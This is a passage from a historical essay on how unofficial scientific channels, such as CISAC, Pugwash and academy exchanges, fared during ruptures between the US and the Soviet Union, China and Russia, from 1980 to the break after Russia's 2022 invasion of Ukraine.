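The Bukovsky Archive, a collection of secret Communist Party papers that the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky copied in 1992, includes *US and Soviet Academies of Science* (1980), which contains a letter the Soviet academy sent to the Party's Central Committee in December 1980. The academy reported that the Americans had suggested the talks twice, in Moscow in June and in the United States in August, and that Thomas Malone, the NAS's foreign secretary, saw them as one way to restore the meetings the Americans had broken off. The Soviet academy could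 therefore hope to get its workshops back without doing anything for Sakharov. In practice, the Americans kept the two separate, going ahead with the talks while the workshops stayed suspended.

On 16 December the Central Committee's Secretariat, which ran the Party's daily business, approved preliminary talks in Moscow the following month. Five secretaries voted in favour, among them the Party's chief ideologist, Mikhail Suslov. They told the academy to agree the delegation's membership and instructions with the Foreign Ministry and the Party's science department, then submit them to the Central Committee for confirmation. The distribution list included the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, and the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov.

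The decision is much better evidence about access than the recollections of people who ran the channels. The men in charge of Soviet foreign and defence policy were on the distribution list before the talks began, and the Foreign Ministry contributed to the delegates' instructions. Anything the delegates brought home would reach officials who were expecting it, although the document can't show whether they took it seriously.

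It also shows the drawback of that access. The Central Committee had confirmed the Soviet delegates' instructions, so they could listen to a new argument and report it, but accepting it during the meeting would have been rash. The Americans, as private experts, could speak more freely, but nobody in Washington had made a similar commitment to hear what they learned.

Specialists from the two academies held an exploratory meeting in June 1981 and their first full meeting in January 1982. By then, Poland's communist government had declared martial law, in December 1981, and President Ronald Reagan had announced that he would not renew the détente-era agreements on energy and on science and technology. CISAC did not depend on those agreements. According to the National Academies, the NAS's parent organisation, the committees were still meeting more than 20 years later, and CISAC had added talks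 with Chinese scientists in 1988.

### The Corson report

Officials in Washington, mainly in the Defense Department, also attacked the exchange programme for a reason unrelated to Afghanistan or Sakharov. They argued that it made little sense to cooperate with a country that was using every means to acquire American military technology. The US government refused some visas, kept Soviet visitors out of particular laboratories and limited what their American hosts could discuss with them. The hosts also noticed a greater FBI presence.

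The NAS asked a panel under Dale Corson of Cornell University to study the problem, and the panel reported in September 1982. It agreed that the Soviet Union had obtained a great deal of American technology, much of it useful for weapons, but found that universities and open scientific communication accounted for an insignificant share. It said controls on research would slow American science and make high-technology companies lose customers. The panel preferred to keep ahead of the Soviet Union through faster research, which it called "security by accomplishment", rather than rely on secrecy.

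As in 1977, the academy had chosen the people who judged its own programme. The Kaysen panel had seen little to worry about then, but five years later the Corson panel reported a finding unwelcome to the academy. Soviet officials had sometimes given exchange visitors information-gathering assignments, and the visitors had strayed beyond their agreed fields of study to carry them out.

### The airliner and the missile talks

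In early 1983 Garwin and other members of CISAC discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons with Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist and vice-president of the Soviet academy. That August the Soviet government announced that it would stop testing such weapons and submitted a draft treaty to the United Nations. In *Arms Control Physics* (1989), the physicist Frank von Hippel writes that the CISAC discussions helped persuade the Soviet government, and that the draft drew considerably on a model treaty by Garwin and another American physicist, Kurt Gottfried.

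Von Hippel chaired the FAS and knew Velikhov well, but he cites no Soviet document for this. The case is still better than most because only a few months separated the talks from the decision, Velikhov had access to the leadership, and the two treaty texts can be compared. But the Soviet Union had already tested an anti-satellite weapon, and the US Air Force was about to test a more advanced one, so a mutual halt would have suited Moscow anyway. Garwin and Gottfried's ideas could also have reached Soviet officials without CISAC. The United States did not accept the proposal.

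On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. In November American missiles began to arrive in Western Europe, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks on intermediate-range missiles. The talks on long-range weapons stopped in December. The two governments did not negotiate on nuclear arms again until March 1985.

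Four Americans from the FAS, including von Hippel, visited the Soviet Union that same November in answer to an open letter from Soviet academicians. Reagan had proposed a vast missile defence programme, soon nicknamed "Star Wars", in March, and the academicians had asked whether American scientists now believed in such defences. Velikhov then invited the FAS, which accepted although it was still taking part in the partial boycott over Sakharov. Around the same time, Velikhov travelled to Washington at Senator Edward Kennedy's invitation to testify about nuclear winter, the cold and darkness that might follow a nuclear war.

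CISAC also kept going. Participants at its April 1986 meeting referred to discussions in 1985 and about two years before, according to the privileged minutes of the National Academy of Sciences (1986). At least one of those discussions probably took place while the official negotiations were suspended.

The 1986 minutes show in unusual detail how these talks worked. The physicists Wolfgang Panofsky and Roald Sagdeev led the two delegations for three days in Washington. The agenda ranged from halving nuclear arsenals to biological weapons. When the delegates discussed how to tell nuclear cruise missiles from conventional ones, Andrei Kokoshin said he did not know how the negotiators in Geneva were handling the problem. Panofsky then asked whether the Soviet side wanted to verify the difference or ban both kinds. Kokoshin said he personally favored banning the whole class.

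A Soviet delegate named Ustinov said only small details stood in the way of a treaty on chemical weapons. Paul Doty, who had led the American side of the study group on missile defence in the 1960s, compared the negotiations to crossing a stream on rocks. He said the Soviets thought the last step to the bank was short, while the Americans thought it was long. Neither delegation had brought an offer, but each went home with a better idea of where the other expected trouble.

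By then Soviet and American scientists had swapped roles on missile defence. In the 1960s the Americans had tried to convince their Soviet colleagues that such defences were futile. In 1983 Velikhov founded a committee of Soviet scientists to convince Washington of the same thing, with American scientists as intermediaries. Von Hippel thought the committee's direct effect on the American debate was negligible. He thought it had more influence in Moscow, where its calculations helped persuade Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, to rely on cheap countermeasures instead of building a rival system.

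### How much of the exchange survived

Verdicts on the academies' exchange in these years seem contradictory. The National Research Council writes that the programme continued "uninterrupted" and that individual visits went on "unabated". It also records that the exchange fell to 50 person-months a year and that the NAS's leaders judged in 1985 that their channels to the Soviet academy had atrophied.

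The council blames budget cuts for the fall in numbers, and Handler's testimony partly supports this. He gave the size of the programme in January 1980 as 100 person-months a year in each direction, or about 30 people. If that was the actual number of visits rather than the agreed quota, more than half of the decline from the peak of 167 had happened before the moratorium began.

After 1980, the effects of money and politics are harder to separate. According to the council's summary of more than 25 American evaluations of scientific cooperation, funding had risen and fallen with the political relationship. Some Americans also refused to receive Soviet visitors because of the treatment of dissidents, and these refusals would not appear in budget figures.

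Contact between the academies' leaders atrophied. The academies had held 23 joint workshops by 1981, prominent events that the two institutions had to plan together. Visits by individual researchers needed no such planning, so they could continue for years without giving the leaders much reason to talk. This is probably why the NAS found that it could no longer hope for effective Soviet help with human rights cases, even though scientists were still travelling in both directions.

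In 1985, after considerable debate, the NAS's council dropped the condition it had set in 1980 and decided to resume the full programme while Sakharov was still in Gorky. In return, it slowly began to get answers about other persecuted scientists, but the answers were usually discouraging. The Soviet academy would intervene only for its own former employees, who made up less than 10 per cent of the names on the American lists. It often said that the others could not leave because they had once had access to state secrets.

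Gorbachev allowed Sakharov to return to Moscow in December 1986, as part of a wider relaxation of political controls. Neither the moratorium nor its end was clearly responsible for his return.

Doel found that many American participants nonetheless remember the 1980s as a golden age of joint work with Soviet scientists. Much of that work took place in the easier second half of the decade, but some came earlier. The 1972 agreement on environmental protection stayed in force, and American and Soviet seismologists were meeting in Moscow under it in 1982. Seismologists could therefore keep working together during a decade in which physicists lost conferences.

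### Pugwash after Afghanistan

Pugwash never imposed a moratorium. It held a workshop on nuclear forces in Europe in Geneva on 19 and 20 January 1980, about three weeks after the invasion and two days before Sakharov's exile. Its leaders had called the meeting on 16 December, before the invasion, because NATO had just decided to station new American missiles in Western Europe, and nobody seems to have considered cancelling it.

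The Pugwash newsletter (1980) lists 33 participants from 19 countries at a workshop. They included Valentin Falin, a member of the Soviet Central Committee and former ambassador to West Germany; Leslie Gelb, who had recently run the State Department's work on political and military affairs; and a Polish deputy foreign minister. Pugwash could still bring together people with access to both governments while Washington was turning away a Soviet deputy minister who wanted to talk about science policy. The participants called for an early return to negotiations, and the organisers planned a second workshop for April.

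However, Pugwash's Geneva office had already taken sides over the missiles. In the autumn of 1979 it supplied members in NATO countries with material against the plan and encouraged them to act. These members called for talks and for both alliances to stop adding such weapons, including SS-20s. The Soviet Union had been deploying SS-20s for about two years, and NATO had not yet deployed its new missiles, so a freeze would have favoured Moscow. Martin Kaplan, the director-general, thought Pugwash might deserve some credit for Dutch and Belgian reluctance to accept the missiles. A NATO government would have had reason to see Pugwash as a campaigner against the missiles as well as a meeting place.

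Contact between the scientists continued without difficulty. Pugwash (1981) lists another workshop on nuclear forces in Europe and a symposium on new weapons in London in December 1980. The annual Pugwash conference met in Warsaw in August 1982, while Poland was under martial law.

One idea from the Pugwash workshops of these years may have had a large effect. A group of West Europeans, including the Danish physicist Anders Boserup, argued that both alliances should keep weapons suited to defence and get rid of those suited to invasion, above all tanks. In February 1987 they presented the idea to Gorbachev's advisers at a forum in Moscow, and Boserup, two colleagues and von Hippel later explained it in a letter to Gorbachev. In late 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would remove 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe, about half the Soviet total there. Von Hippel thinks these contacts probably helped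 provide the intellectual basis for the decision. Gorbachev also badly needed to spend less on his army, which would explain why he wanted cuts but not why he chose tanks.

### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet underground nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration declined. American weapons laboratories had long argued that Soviet scientists could hide small underground tests from distant instruments. The "black boxes" proposed in 1962 were meant to solve that problem, but the two governments had never installed them.

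At a conference in Copenhagen that September, Velikhov told von Hippel that the Soviet government might let an outside group set up seismic instruments on its territory. Several people in the West had similar plans, including Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation. In early 1986 he wrote to Reagan and Gorbachev asking for permission to build private monitoring stations in both countries.

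The Soviet Foreign Ministry rejected the plan, and Cochran was ready to give up. Jeremy Stone, the head of the FAS, suggested that he try the Soviet academy instead. In March 1986 Stone invited Cochran to a meeting in Virginia with a Soviet delegation under Sagdeev, who led the Soviet side at the CISAC talks days or weeks later. The delegation liked the idea.

Von Hippel went to Moscow in April with a group of Western parliamentarians. They had a polite but inconclusive meeting with the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, and then went to see Velikhov, who immediately asked whether they had any good ideas. Velikhov and von Hippel arranged a workshop for the following month. Two of the three plans discussed there depended on the American government. The NRDC could start at once with private money, so the participants chose the NRDC's plan and added technical features from the other two.

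The NRDC and the Soviet academy agreed to set up three stations around each country's main test site. Less than two months later, American seismologists were recording data in Kazakhstan, 100 kilometres from the Soviet site.

The Foreign Ministry's refusal shows how valuable the academy's access was. Velikhov used his personal relationship with Gorbachev to obtain for a private American group what Soviet diplomats had just denied it. Critics had complained for years that Soviet academicians were too close to the state, but in this case that closeness allowed them to bypass the Foreign Ministry.

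Von Hippel, who helped to arrange the project and so is not a neutral judge, believes that it had a bigger political impact than Gorbachev's halt to testing. The project showed that the Soviet government would accept monitoring on its own soil. Later, in December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles under a treaty with extensive inspections. Gorbachev already wanted to prove that a test ban could be verified, and the seismologists gave him a way to do it. The United States continued testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987.

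Velikhov had been meeting American arms control scientists since 1983 at the latest, but they could not put instruments in Kazakhstan until there was a Soviet leader who wanted the instruments there.

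## Chinese scientists and the West, 1957–2024

Soviet scientists attended Pugwash conferences through every crisis from Berlin to Afghanistan. Chinese scientists stopped attending after 1960 and did not formally take part again until 1985. No break in Soviet attendance lasted nearly as long, so the Soviet cases are an uncertain guide to what Chinese scientists could do in a crisis.

### Twenty-five years away from Pugwash

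Chinese officials took charge of relations with Pugwash before the first conference met. After the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, Bertrand Russell and the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie wrote to Li Siguang, a Chinese geologist they knew through professional networks. The letters reached the office of Premier Zhou Enlai. Foreign Ministry officials held many meetings about the manifesto and drafted replies in Li's name, but Li took no part, and Russell never received an answer.

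Zhou Peiyuan, a theoretical physicist with a doctorate from Caltech, had more freedom to act. According to *Minding the Gap* (2020), China's leaders let him attend four Pugwash conferences between 1957 and 1960. *China's "People's Diplomacy" and the Pugwash Conferences* uses Chinese archives to show that senior Communist Party officials helped choose the Chinese participants and decide what they would say. The officials wanted to win over sympathetic foreigners and display China's solidarity with the Soviet Union. In 1960 they may also have hoped to open a back channel to the incoming Kennedy administration. Jerome Wiesner and Walt Rostow, who would soon join that administration, attended the Moscow conference that November. Any approach the Chinese made to them had no known result.

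American visa refusals, which Cyrus Eaton blamed in 1960, explain at most part of the Chinese scientists' absence. According to Sachse, the American organisers replied that nobody had yet looked into an American venue, and that the Soviet scientists had offered Moscow because every earlier conference had been in the West. American visas might well have been a problem at Stowe in 1961, since the United States did not recognise the government in Beijing. But they can't explain why the Chinese stayed away from the conferences in England in 1962 and India in 1964.

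The quarrel between China and the Soviet Union is a better explanation. Khrushchev withdrew Soviet technical advisers from China in the summer of 1960, and after that Beijing had little reason to show solidarity with Moscow at conferences. Barrett (2022), in *‘Friends and Comrades, We Fight against Imperialism’*, also treats 1960 as the turning point and attributes it to domestic politics as well as international events.

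The 1963 test ban treaty, for which Pugwash later claimed some credit, looked hostile to China's leaders. Zhou Enlai asked Zhu Guangya, the technical leader of China's bomb project, for a report on it, which Zhu titled "The Ban on Nuclear Tests Is a Big Scam". He argued that the Americans and Russians had already carried out nearly all the tests they needed and could do the rest underground. China had not yet tested a bomb and needed to begin in the atmosphere, where the treaty banned tests. Wang (2019), in *Controlled Exchanges*, writes that Zhu concluded the treaty's main purpose was to stop China's programme. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964. Two years later the Cultural Revolution began, and foreign connections became dangerous for Chinese scientists.

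Some friendships survived. *Minding the Gap* emphasises those of Zhou Peiyuan and the British chemist Dorothy Hodgkin, who were at the centre of efforts to bring China back. When Wiesner visited China in 1974, he renewed his acquaintance with Zhou, whom he knew from the early conferences. These ties helped restore contact when China's leaders wanted it, but for 25 years the friendships could not bring a Chinese delegation to a conference.

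The American academy had been trying to restart scientific exchanges with China since the mid-1960s, but succeeded only after President Nixon's visit in 1972. Even then, the Chinese government preferred to deal with private American groups. Wang explains that it wanted official contacts to wait until Washington withdrew its recognition of Taiwan and established relations with Beijing, which happened in 1979.

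### Panofsky and the bomb designers

According to Medeiros's *Rebuilding Bilateral Consensus* (2001), American and Chinese officials began discussing arms control in the early 1980s. CISAC, the arms control committee of the U.S. National Academy of Sciences, did not start its own talks with the Chinese until 1988, but it reached the people who designed China's nuclear weapons.

Wolfgang Panofsky, CISAC's chairman, had an unusual advantage because he was the official adviser on a particle collider that China was building in Beijing, and the country's leaders valued his help. When he first proposed arms control talks, the Chinese Academy of Sciences replied that it was the wrong partner because it was a civilian institution. But on 23 May 1988 he met with about 30 Chinese scientists and analysts, many of them from the weapons programme, including Yu Min, the chief designer of China's hydrogen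 bomb. The only other American present was a student Panofsky had recruited to take notes.

The Chinese participants asked who paid for CISAC and whether the American government followed its advice. Panofsky said the money came from private foundations and the academy's own funds, and that he could not be certain CISAC had any influence. One of the Chinese asked whether scientists who accepted government money for the talks would still be speaking independently. Panofsky replied that he had faced the same imbalance with the Soviet academy, and that informal discussions were still worthwhile if both sides briefed their governments.

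Zhu Guangya, whose approval mattered most, did not come. Panofsky's friend T. D. Lee, a Chinese American Nobel laureate, arranged for Panofsky and Zhu to have lunch the next day. Lee and Zhu had known each other since at least 1946, when the Chinese Nationalist government sent them to the United States in a small group of students to learn how to make atomic bombs. Zhu mentioned the "political sensitivity" of setting up a Chinese committee but promised to do his best. Lee also wrote to Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who still had influence over nuclear policy, asking him to let Zhu take part.

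The first formal meeting took place in Beijing on 7 and 8 October 1988, with six Chinese participants and an interpreter. Hu Side, one of the six, later recalled that Zhu had needed permission from the Central Military Commission, China's highest military authority, to open the talks. The Chinese scientists reported to Zhu every night, and he suggested questions and opinions for the next day. At the closing banquet, Panofsky began telling Zhu what had happened and was puzzled by his lack of interest in the details, which Zhu had presumably already heard.

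This was much like the Soviet arrangement of 1980, in which Party leaders approved the talks and the delegates' instructions. The Chinese participants could speak less freely than the Americans, but someone who ran the weapons programme knew of the views they presented. On the American side, State Department officials briefed the CISAC delegation before it left, and Winston Lord, the American ambassador, warned Panofsky that the Chinese might fill the time with prepared papers to avoid discussion.

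Hu opposed a treaty that would allow tests below a certain size, and he gave the Americans a technical reason. The first stage of a hydrogen bomb is a smaller nuclear explosion that sets off the rest. He said this stage was the main problem for designers and usually yielded less than 10 kilotons, so a 10-kiloton limit would make little military difference, and even a one-kiloton limit would permit experiments. He wanted the superpowers to cut their tests to between one and three a year instead. In private, other Chinese told Panofsky's group that Beijing was softening its demand that the superpowers make deep cuts and stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons before China joined any negotiations.

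### Tiananmen and the lost meetings

The two sides agreed in October 1988 to continue, but they did not meet again for three years. In June 1989 Chinese troops shot and killed pro-democracy demonstrators in Beijing, and the NAS suspended exchanges with China. Wang found that the CISAC meetings planned for the United States in 1989 or 1990 apparently never took place, most likely because of the suspension. The talks resumed in Irvine, California, in October 1991.

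In 1980 the NAS had exempted CISAC's Soviet talks from its moratorium over Sakharov. It seems not to have protected the Chinese talks in the same way, although the case for keeping open a channel about nuclear weapons was similar. The Chinese talks were easy to let lapse because the two sides had met formally only once and China had no standing committee to keep the talks going.

The governments did not need the scientists in those months. President George H. W. Bush publicly suspended high-level contacts, but in July 1989 he secretly sent Brent Scowcroft, his national security adviser, to Beijing. Unlike Panofsky, Scowcroft could speak for the president.

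Zhu used the interval to build up the Chinese side. In September 1990 he called a meeting at the defence science commission, where he was a senior official, to expand its staff for arms control studies. In 1991 he became chairman of a new Chinese Scientists' Group on Arms Control, CISAC's permanent counterpart. It later moved from the commission to a peace association that was nominally nongovernmental, but all its members were government employees.

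At Irvine, on his first visit to the United States since 1950, Zhu told the Americans that people had exaggerated the military importance of nuclear weapons, which he had spent his career building. He also praised the idea that nuclear powers should pledge never to use them first, as China had done in 1964. The Americans at Irvine who agreed that nuclear weapons should only deter other nuclear weapons had come closer to Chinese policy than Zhu had to American policy.

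Other American scientists were still arguing about whether to go to China at all. Three years after the crackdown, Hoke reported in *U.S. Scientists Wary Of Traveling To China* that entomologists and physicists had hotly debated whether to hold meetings in Beijing. No one has shown that the suspension or these protests changed Chinese policy towards the demonstrators.

### What the Chinese talks changed

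Panofsky believed that CISAC had helped persuade China to give up "peaceful nuclear explosions", the use of nuclear devices for engineering work such as excavation. He had told the Chinese about American and Soviet failures with them, and thought this probably helped lead China to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. The physicist He Zuoxiu, who had defended such explosions in the talks, did change his mind, but he said it was because he had recognised the pollution they would cause, and that Panofsky had not persuaded him.

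The dates give little support to Panofsky's case. In the negotiations for a comprehensive test ban, China kept asking for an exemption for peaceful explosions until June 1996, four years after it joined the earlier treaty. The scientists' arguments may have influenced the final concession, but so may pressure from the many governments that wanted to finish the negotiations.

Richard Garwin, CISAC's longest-serving member, has listed China's signature of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996 among the committee's main achievements. Zhu and his colleagues, however, had foreseen such a ban by 1986, two years before they met with CISAC. They persuaded their government to speed up underground testing before a ban could stop it, and did so again when a ban became likely in 1992. These tests helped them perfect a neutron bomb and make other warheads smaller. The last one took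 place on 29 July 1996, and Beijing announced a halt to testing hours later.

CISAC gave Chinese scientists a better understanding of arms control and, quite possibly, a better idea of how soon they needed to finish their tests. Both may have helped China prepare for the treaty. Wang notes that restrictions on Chinese archives make the effect of the talks hard to judge.

The talks had a clearer effect on Chinese expertise. Zhu made arms control physics a recognised branch of applied physics and began training students in it. The people CISAC met in the 1990s had colleagues and successors who could follow a technical argument and explain it to their superiors. Like the Soviet scientists who had worked through the case against missile defences in the 1960s, they could help if their leaders wanted an agreement.

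### The Taiwan Strait, 1995–96

In June 1995 the United States allowed Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, to visit Cornell University, where he had studied. Beijing recalled its ambassador, postponed its defence minister's visit to Washington and put off talks on missile exports and nuclear cooperation. Chinese forces fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan in July 1995 and March 1996, and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area. The defence minister visited Washington in December 1996.

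Some unofficial contact continued around this crisis. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a private American organisation, had held policy dialogues with the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs since 1984. The Chinese delegation to the first dialogue met Vice President Bush and the secretaries of state and defense. The committee's *Historic First* dates the eighth dialogue to 1996 and the ninth to 1997. If the eighth took place after the missile firings in March, it shows that contact recovered quickly, but not that anyone was meeting at the most dangerous moment. The participants were also mainly foreign policy experts and public figures rather than scientists.

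Wang lists no interruption of CISAC's talks in these years, and China still signed the test ban six months after the last missile firings. The military confrontation over Taiwan seems to have done less damage to scientists' channels than the crackdown of 1989.

### Belgrade and the Cox Report

The first of two shocks within three weeks came on 7 May 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, killing three Chinese journalists. The American government said it was a mistake, but the Chinese government refused to believe this. China suspended military contacts and official talks on arms control, non-proliferation and human rights. Military talks resumed in January 2000, after eight months, and arms control talks that July, after fourteen.

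On 25 May a US House committee led by Christopher Cox published a report accusing China of stealing the designs of American nuclear warheads. By then the press had named Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos, as a suspect. He later pleaded guilty to one charge of mishandling secret information, and the prosecution dropped the other 58.

The accusations ended a programme in which American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories worked together. It had grown partly out of CISAC, which, by Garwin's account, arranged the first meeting between experts from the two countries' laboratories. Its main project in the late 1990s was to demonstrate ways to guard and track nuclear material. The American laboratories supplied sensors, computers and software and helped Chinese institutions use them. Both governments had an obvious interest in the work, but it was easy to attack because it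 brought Chinese weapons scientists together with Americans whose secrets they were accused of stealing.

The laboratories' programme never resumed in its earlier form. Under President Obama the two countries cooperated again on preventing proliferation, and in 2017 a joint project removed enriched uranium fuel from Ghana. But before agreeing to anything broader, the Chinese government wanted an American apology for the Cox Report and a statement that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both sides. Congress opposed it. Eighteen years after the programme closed, Chinese officials were still unwilling to risk having their scientists accused of espionage for taking part in an approved project.

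CISAC's talks lasted longer than the laboratory work. They continued under John Holdren, who chaired the committee from 1993 to 2004 and later became Obama's science adviser, and then under the geophysicist Raymond Jeanloz. It is unclear whether any meeting was cancelled because of the events of 1999. In 2008 the two committees published a bilingual glossary of nuclear security terms, one of the few public results of the talks.

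*China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019) advises the two countries to stop trying to change how the other thinks about security, look for small steps that each finds useful for its own reasons, and build confidence by keeping their promises. The glossary fits this advice because it does not require either side to accept the other's nuclear policy. It also makes a misunderstanding like the one over inspections in 1962 less likely.

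### Private talks that governments paid for

Over the following two decades, most serious discussion of nuclear weapons between Americans and Chinese took place outside official talks. The US Defense Department spent about $5 million over 15 years on a series of Track 1.5 meetings, which think tanks organised and military officers from both countries attended. The two governments held very few official meetings on the subject during those years. A Chinese co-host with close ties to the Foreign Ministry and the army helped bring in more senior participants and get support for discussing certain topics.

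The National Academies make a similar case for CISAC, whose agendas include many issues too sensitive for formal talks. Wheeler's *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China* assesses how much unofficial meetings help Americans understand China, a more modest aim than changing Chinese policy. But if Chinese leaders prefer to discuss nuclear weapons unofficially even in quiet times, the survival of unofficial talks during a quarrel is less impressive, because they may only be continuing an arrangement that suits them.

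Even this arrangement broke down for a while. In Sinification's *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks*, the Chinese scholar Liu Chong describes how a Track II dialogue on nuclear strategy resumed after an interruption, meeting in Shanghai in March 2024 for its first in-person session since the pandemic. He also blames the Americans for cancelling many official dialogues. Liu found that the two sides' earlier consensus was weakening and that they disagreed more about basic facts. They were able to meet again, but they had lost some of the understanding they had built up before the interruption.

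Other contact continued during the pandemic. Princeton University's programme on science and global security lists regular seminars with Chinese universities (SGS Princeton, 2024). One in June 2021 covered the lessons of past Taiwan Strait crises for the risk of war between the United States and China. Another, on American strategy in the region, took place on 7 July 2022, less than four weeks before the next Taiwan crisis.

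### Pelosi's visit and Beran's account

Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2 and 3 August 2022. China responded with large military exercises around the island, and on 5 August its Foreign Ministry announced a halt to eight official channels with the United States. It cancelled talks between regional military commanders, annual defence policy talks and meetings on safety at sea. It suspended cooperation on returning illegal migrants, legal assistance in criminal cases, transnational crime and illegal drugs, along with talks on climate change.

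Climate talks came back first. At a summit in Bali that November, just over three months later, President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to resume them. The two did not agree to restore military contacts until they met at Woodside, California, in November 2023. Officials held the next defence policy talks in January 2024, 17 months after the cancellation.

Sarah Beran, who was the senior China official on Biden's National Security Council, says unofficial talks helped during this gap. In KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, she says the American side used Track II dialogues to float ideas about how military contacts could resume, at what level and on what subjects, and then negotiated over those ideas in official channels.

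If Beran is right, this is the clearest case of a government using Track II during a break with China. She was in a position to know, and she describes an official purpose for the talks, which few participants in other dialogues can do. But she does not name the dialogues or say whether scientists took part. She was also about to become president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs several Track II dialogues and depends on people believing they are useful. No Chinese participant or released government document is known to confirm her account.

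The circumstances make it plausible. In June 2023 China's defence minister, Li Shangfu, refused to meet his American counterpart in Singapore, largely because he was under American sanctions. The rank of the participants was therefore an obstacle, and private experts could ask about alternatives without risking another public refusal. But the two governments had other ways to discuss it. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, met China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, in Vienna in May 2023 and in Malta that September.

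The evidence that Track II brought the military talks back sooner is weaker. The Woodside agreement mostly restored meetings that Beijing had cancelled, so the negotiators did not need new ideas about what to resume. Beijing had also dismissed Li three weeks before the summit, which removed the problem of the sanctions on him. Beran's account, if accurate, shows that the channel was used, but not yet that it had an effect. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who also organises Track II talks, told KPBS that such talks can buy time and prepare the ground, but need some support from both governments to work.

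### The arms control talks of 2023–24

American and Chinese officials met in Washington in November 2023 for their first official arms control consultations in years. On 17 July 2024 the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that it had suspended discussions about a second round because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The talks had not resumed by the end of 2024.

Unofficial meetings on the same subject continued. The Shanghai dialogue had taken place four months before the suspension, and Harvard hosted a US–China nuclear workshop in November 2025. *Root Causes of Instability in the Sino-American Relationship* (Ford 2025) contains the remarks Christopher Ford prepared for the workshop. Ford had been responsible for arms control at the State Department in the first Trump administration, so the workshop still drew people who knew how Washington made arms control decisions. But he no longer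 spoke for the government, and the workshop could not replace the official talks.

### Official penalties and unofficial contact

The table sets out what stopped in each rupture and what is known about unofficial contact.

| Rupture | What stopped | Who stopped it | Time until it resumed | Unofficial contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absence from Pugwash, 1960–85 | Chinese participation | Beijing | 25 years | Personal ties |
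| Tiananmen, 1989 | NAS exchanges and apparently CISAC's talks | NAS | 28 months for CISAC | Some scientific meetings, amid protests |
| Taiwan Strait, 1995–96 | Defence minister's visit; missile and nuclear talks | Beijing | About 18 months for the visit | Policy dialogue in 1996 |
| Belgrade embassy, 1999 | Military, arms control and human rights talks | Beijing | 8 months for military talks, 14 for arms control | CISAC's talks continued in later years |
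| Cox Report, 1999 | Cooperation between nuclear laboratories | American side, amid spying accusations | Never in the same form | CISAC's talks continued in later years |
| Pelosi's visit, 2022 | Eight official channels | Beijing | 3 months for climate, 17 for defence policy talks | Track II, used by Washington on Beran's account |
| Arms sales to Taiwan, 2024 | Official arms control consultations | Beijing | Not by the end of 2024 | Nuclear workshop in 2025 |

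Since China's return to Pugwash, Beijing has repeatedly suspended official talks as a penalty. Besides the four cases in the table, it suspended military exchanges over American arms sales to Taiwan in October 2008 and January 2010. It has usually let unofficial talks continue. This makes sense for Beijing, because suspending official talks sends a public message, while private meetings take little effort and provide information about the other side. The two clearest breaks in scientific contact, in 1989 and over the Cox Report, came from the American side. Similarly, the American NAS had suspended its joint meetings with the Soviets in 1980.

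Even with the suspensions of 2008 and 2010, the cases are too few to establish a rule. Some also overlap, since the embassy bombing and the Cox Report came in the same month. Organisations that still run dialogues are more likely to have left accounts of them than those that gave up. Only the crisis of 1995–96 combined missile firings near Taiwan with a large American naval deployment, and neither side attacked the other.

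The Chinese scientists who kept meeting Americans also had their government's permission. The Central Military Commission approved Zhu's talks in 1988 and could just as easily have stopped them. Beijing chose to stay out of Pugwash for a quarter of a century, so such permission cannot be assumed to last, although China then had far fewer scientific and economic ties with the West than it has now.

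## Russian and Western scientists since the invasion of Ukraine

Russia's war against Ukraine is the closest modern test of how a war between great powers would affect scientific contact. NATO countries have armed Ukraine and imposed heavy sanctions on Russia, although they have not fought Russian forces directly. Scientific cooperation mostly continued after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, but much of it ended within weeks of the full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022.

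### After Crimea

CERN first made a formal agreement with the Soviet Union in 1967. In 2019, five years after the annexation of Crimea, it signed a new one with Russia, according to World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow* (2024). Russian researchers also received €14 million in European research money between 2014 and 2020, according to the Atlantic Council's *Sanctioning Putin’s Ukraine War*.

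Unofficial talks on security also continued, and some new ones began. In 2017 the PIR Center in Moscow and the James Martin Center in California set up a working group on arms control, whose recommendations appear in PIR Center's *Pursuing Enhanced Strategic Stability Through Russia-U.S. Dialogue* (2023). In *Amid growing tensions with Russia, a push for meaningful dialogue*, Feldmann reported that the Dartmouth conferences were still running, with a Siberian oilman as co-chair, and that the Pentagon had money for more such efforts. In 2020 and 2021 retired senior officers from the two countries held four online discussions. In the same years NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, convened experts from both sides to discuss cyberattacks on nuclear weapons systems.

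Participants in the *2025 Working Seminar* (2025) of Columbia University's AC4 described scientific dialogue between the two countries as frozen since 2014, and especially after 2022, though "frozen" is too strong for the years before 2022.

### The break of 2022

The Alliance of Science Organisations in Germany acted first, ending all relations with Russia on 25 February 2022. Leopoldina (2022), the country's national academy, called the step unprecedented in the history of German science. The Danish, Dutch and Slovenian governments suspended institutional ties, and the European Commission stopped research payments to Russian partners. On 3 March the Czech Academy of Sciences stopped joint work at all 54 of its institutes. *The CAS suspends or ends scientific activities in Russia and Belarus* (Czech Academy of Sciences, 2022) made an end to the aggression a condition of resuming.

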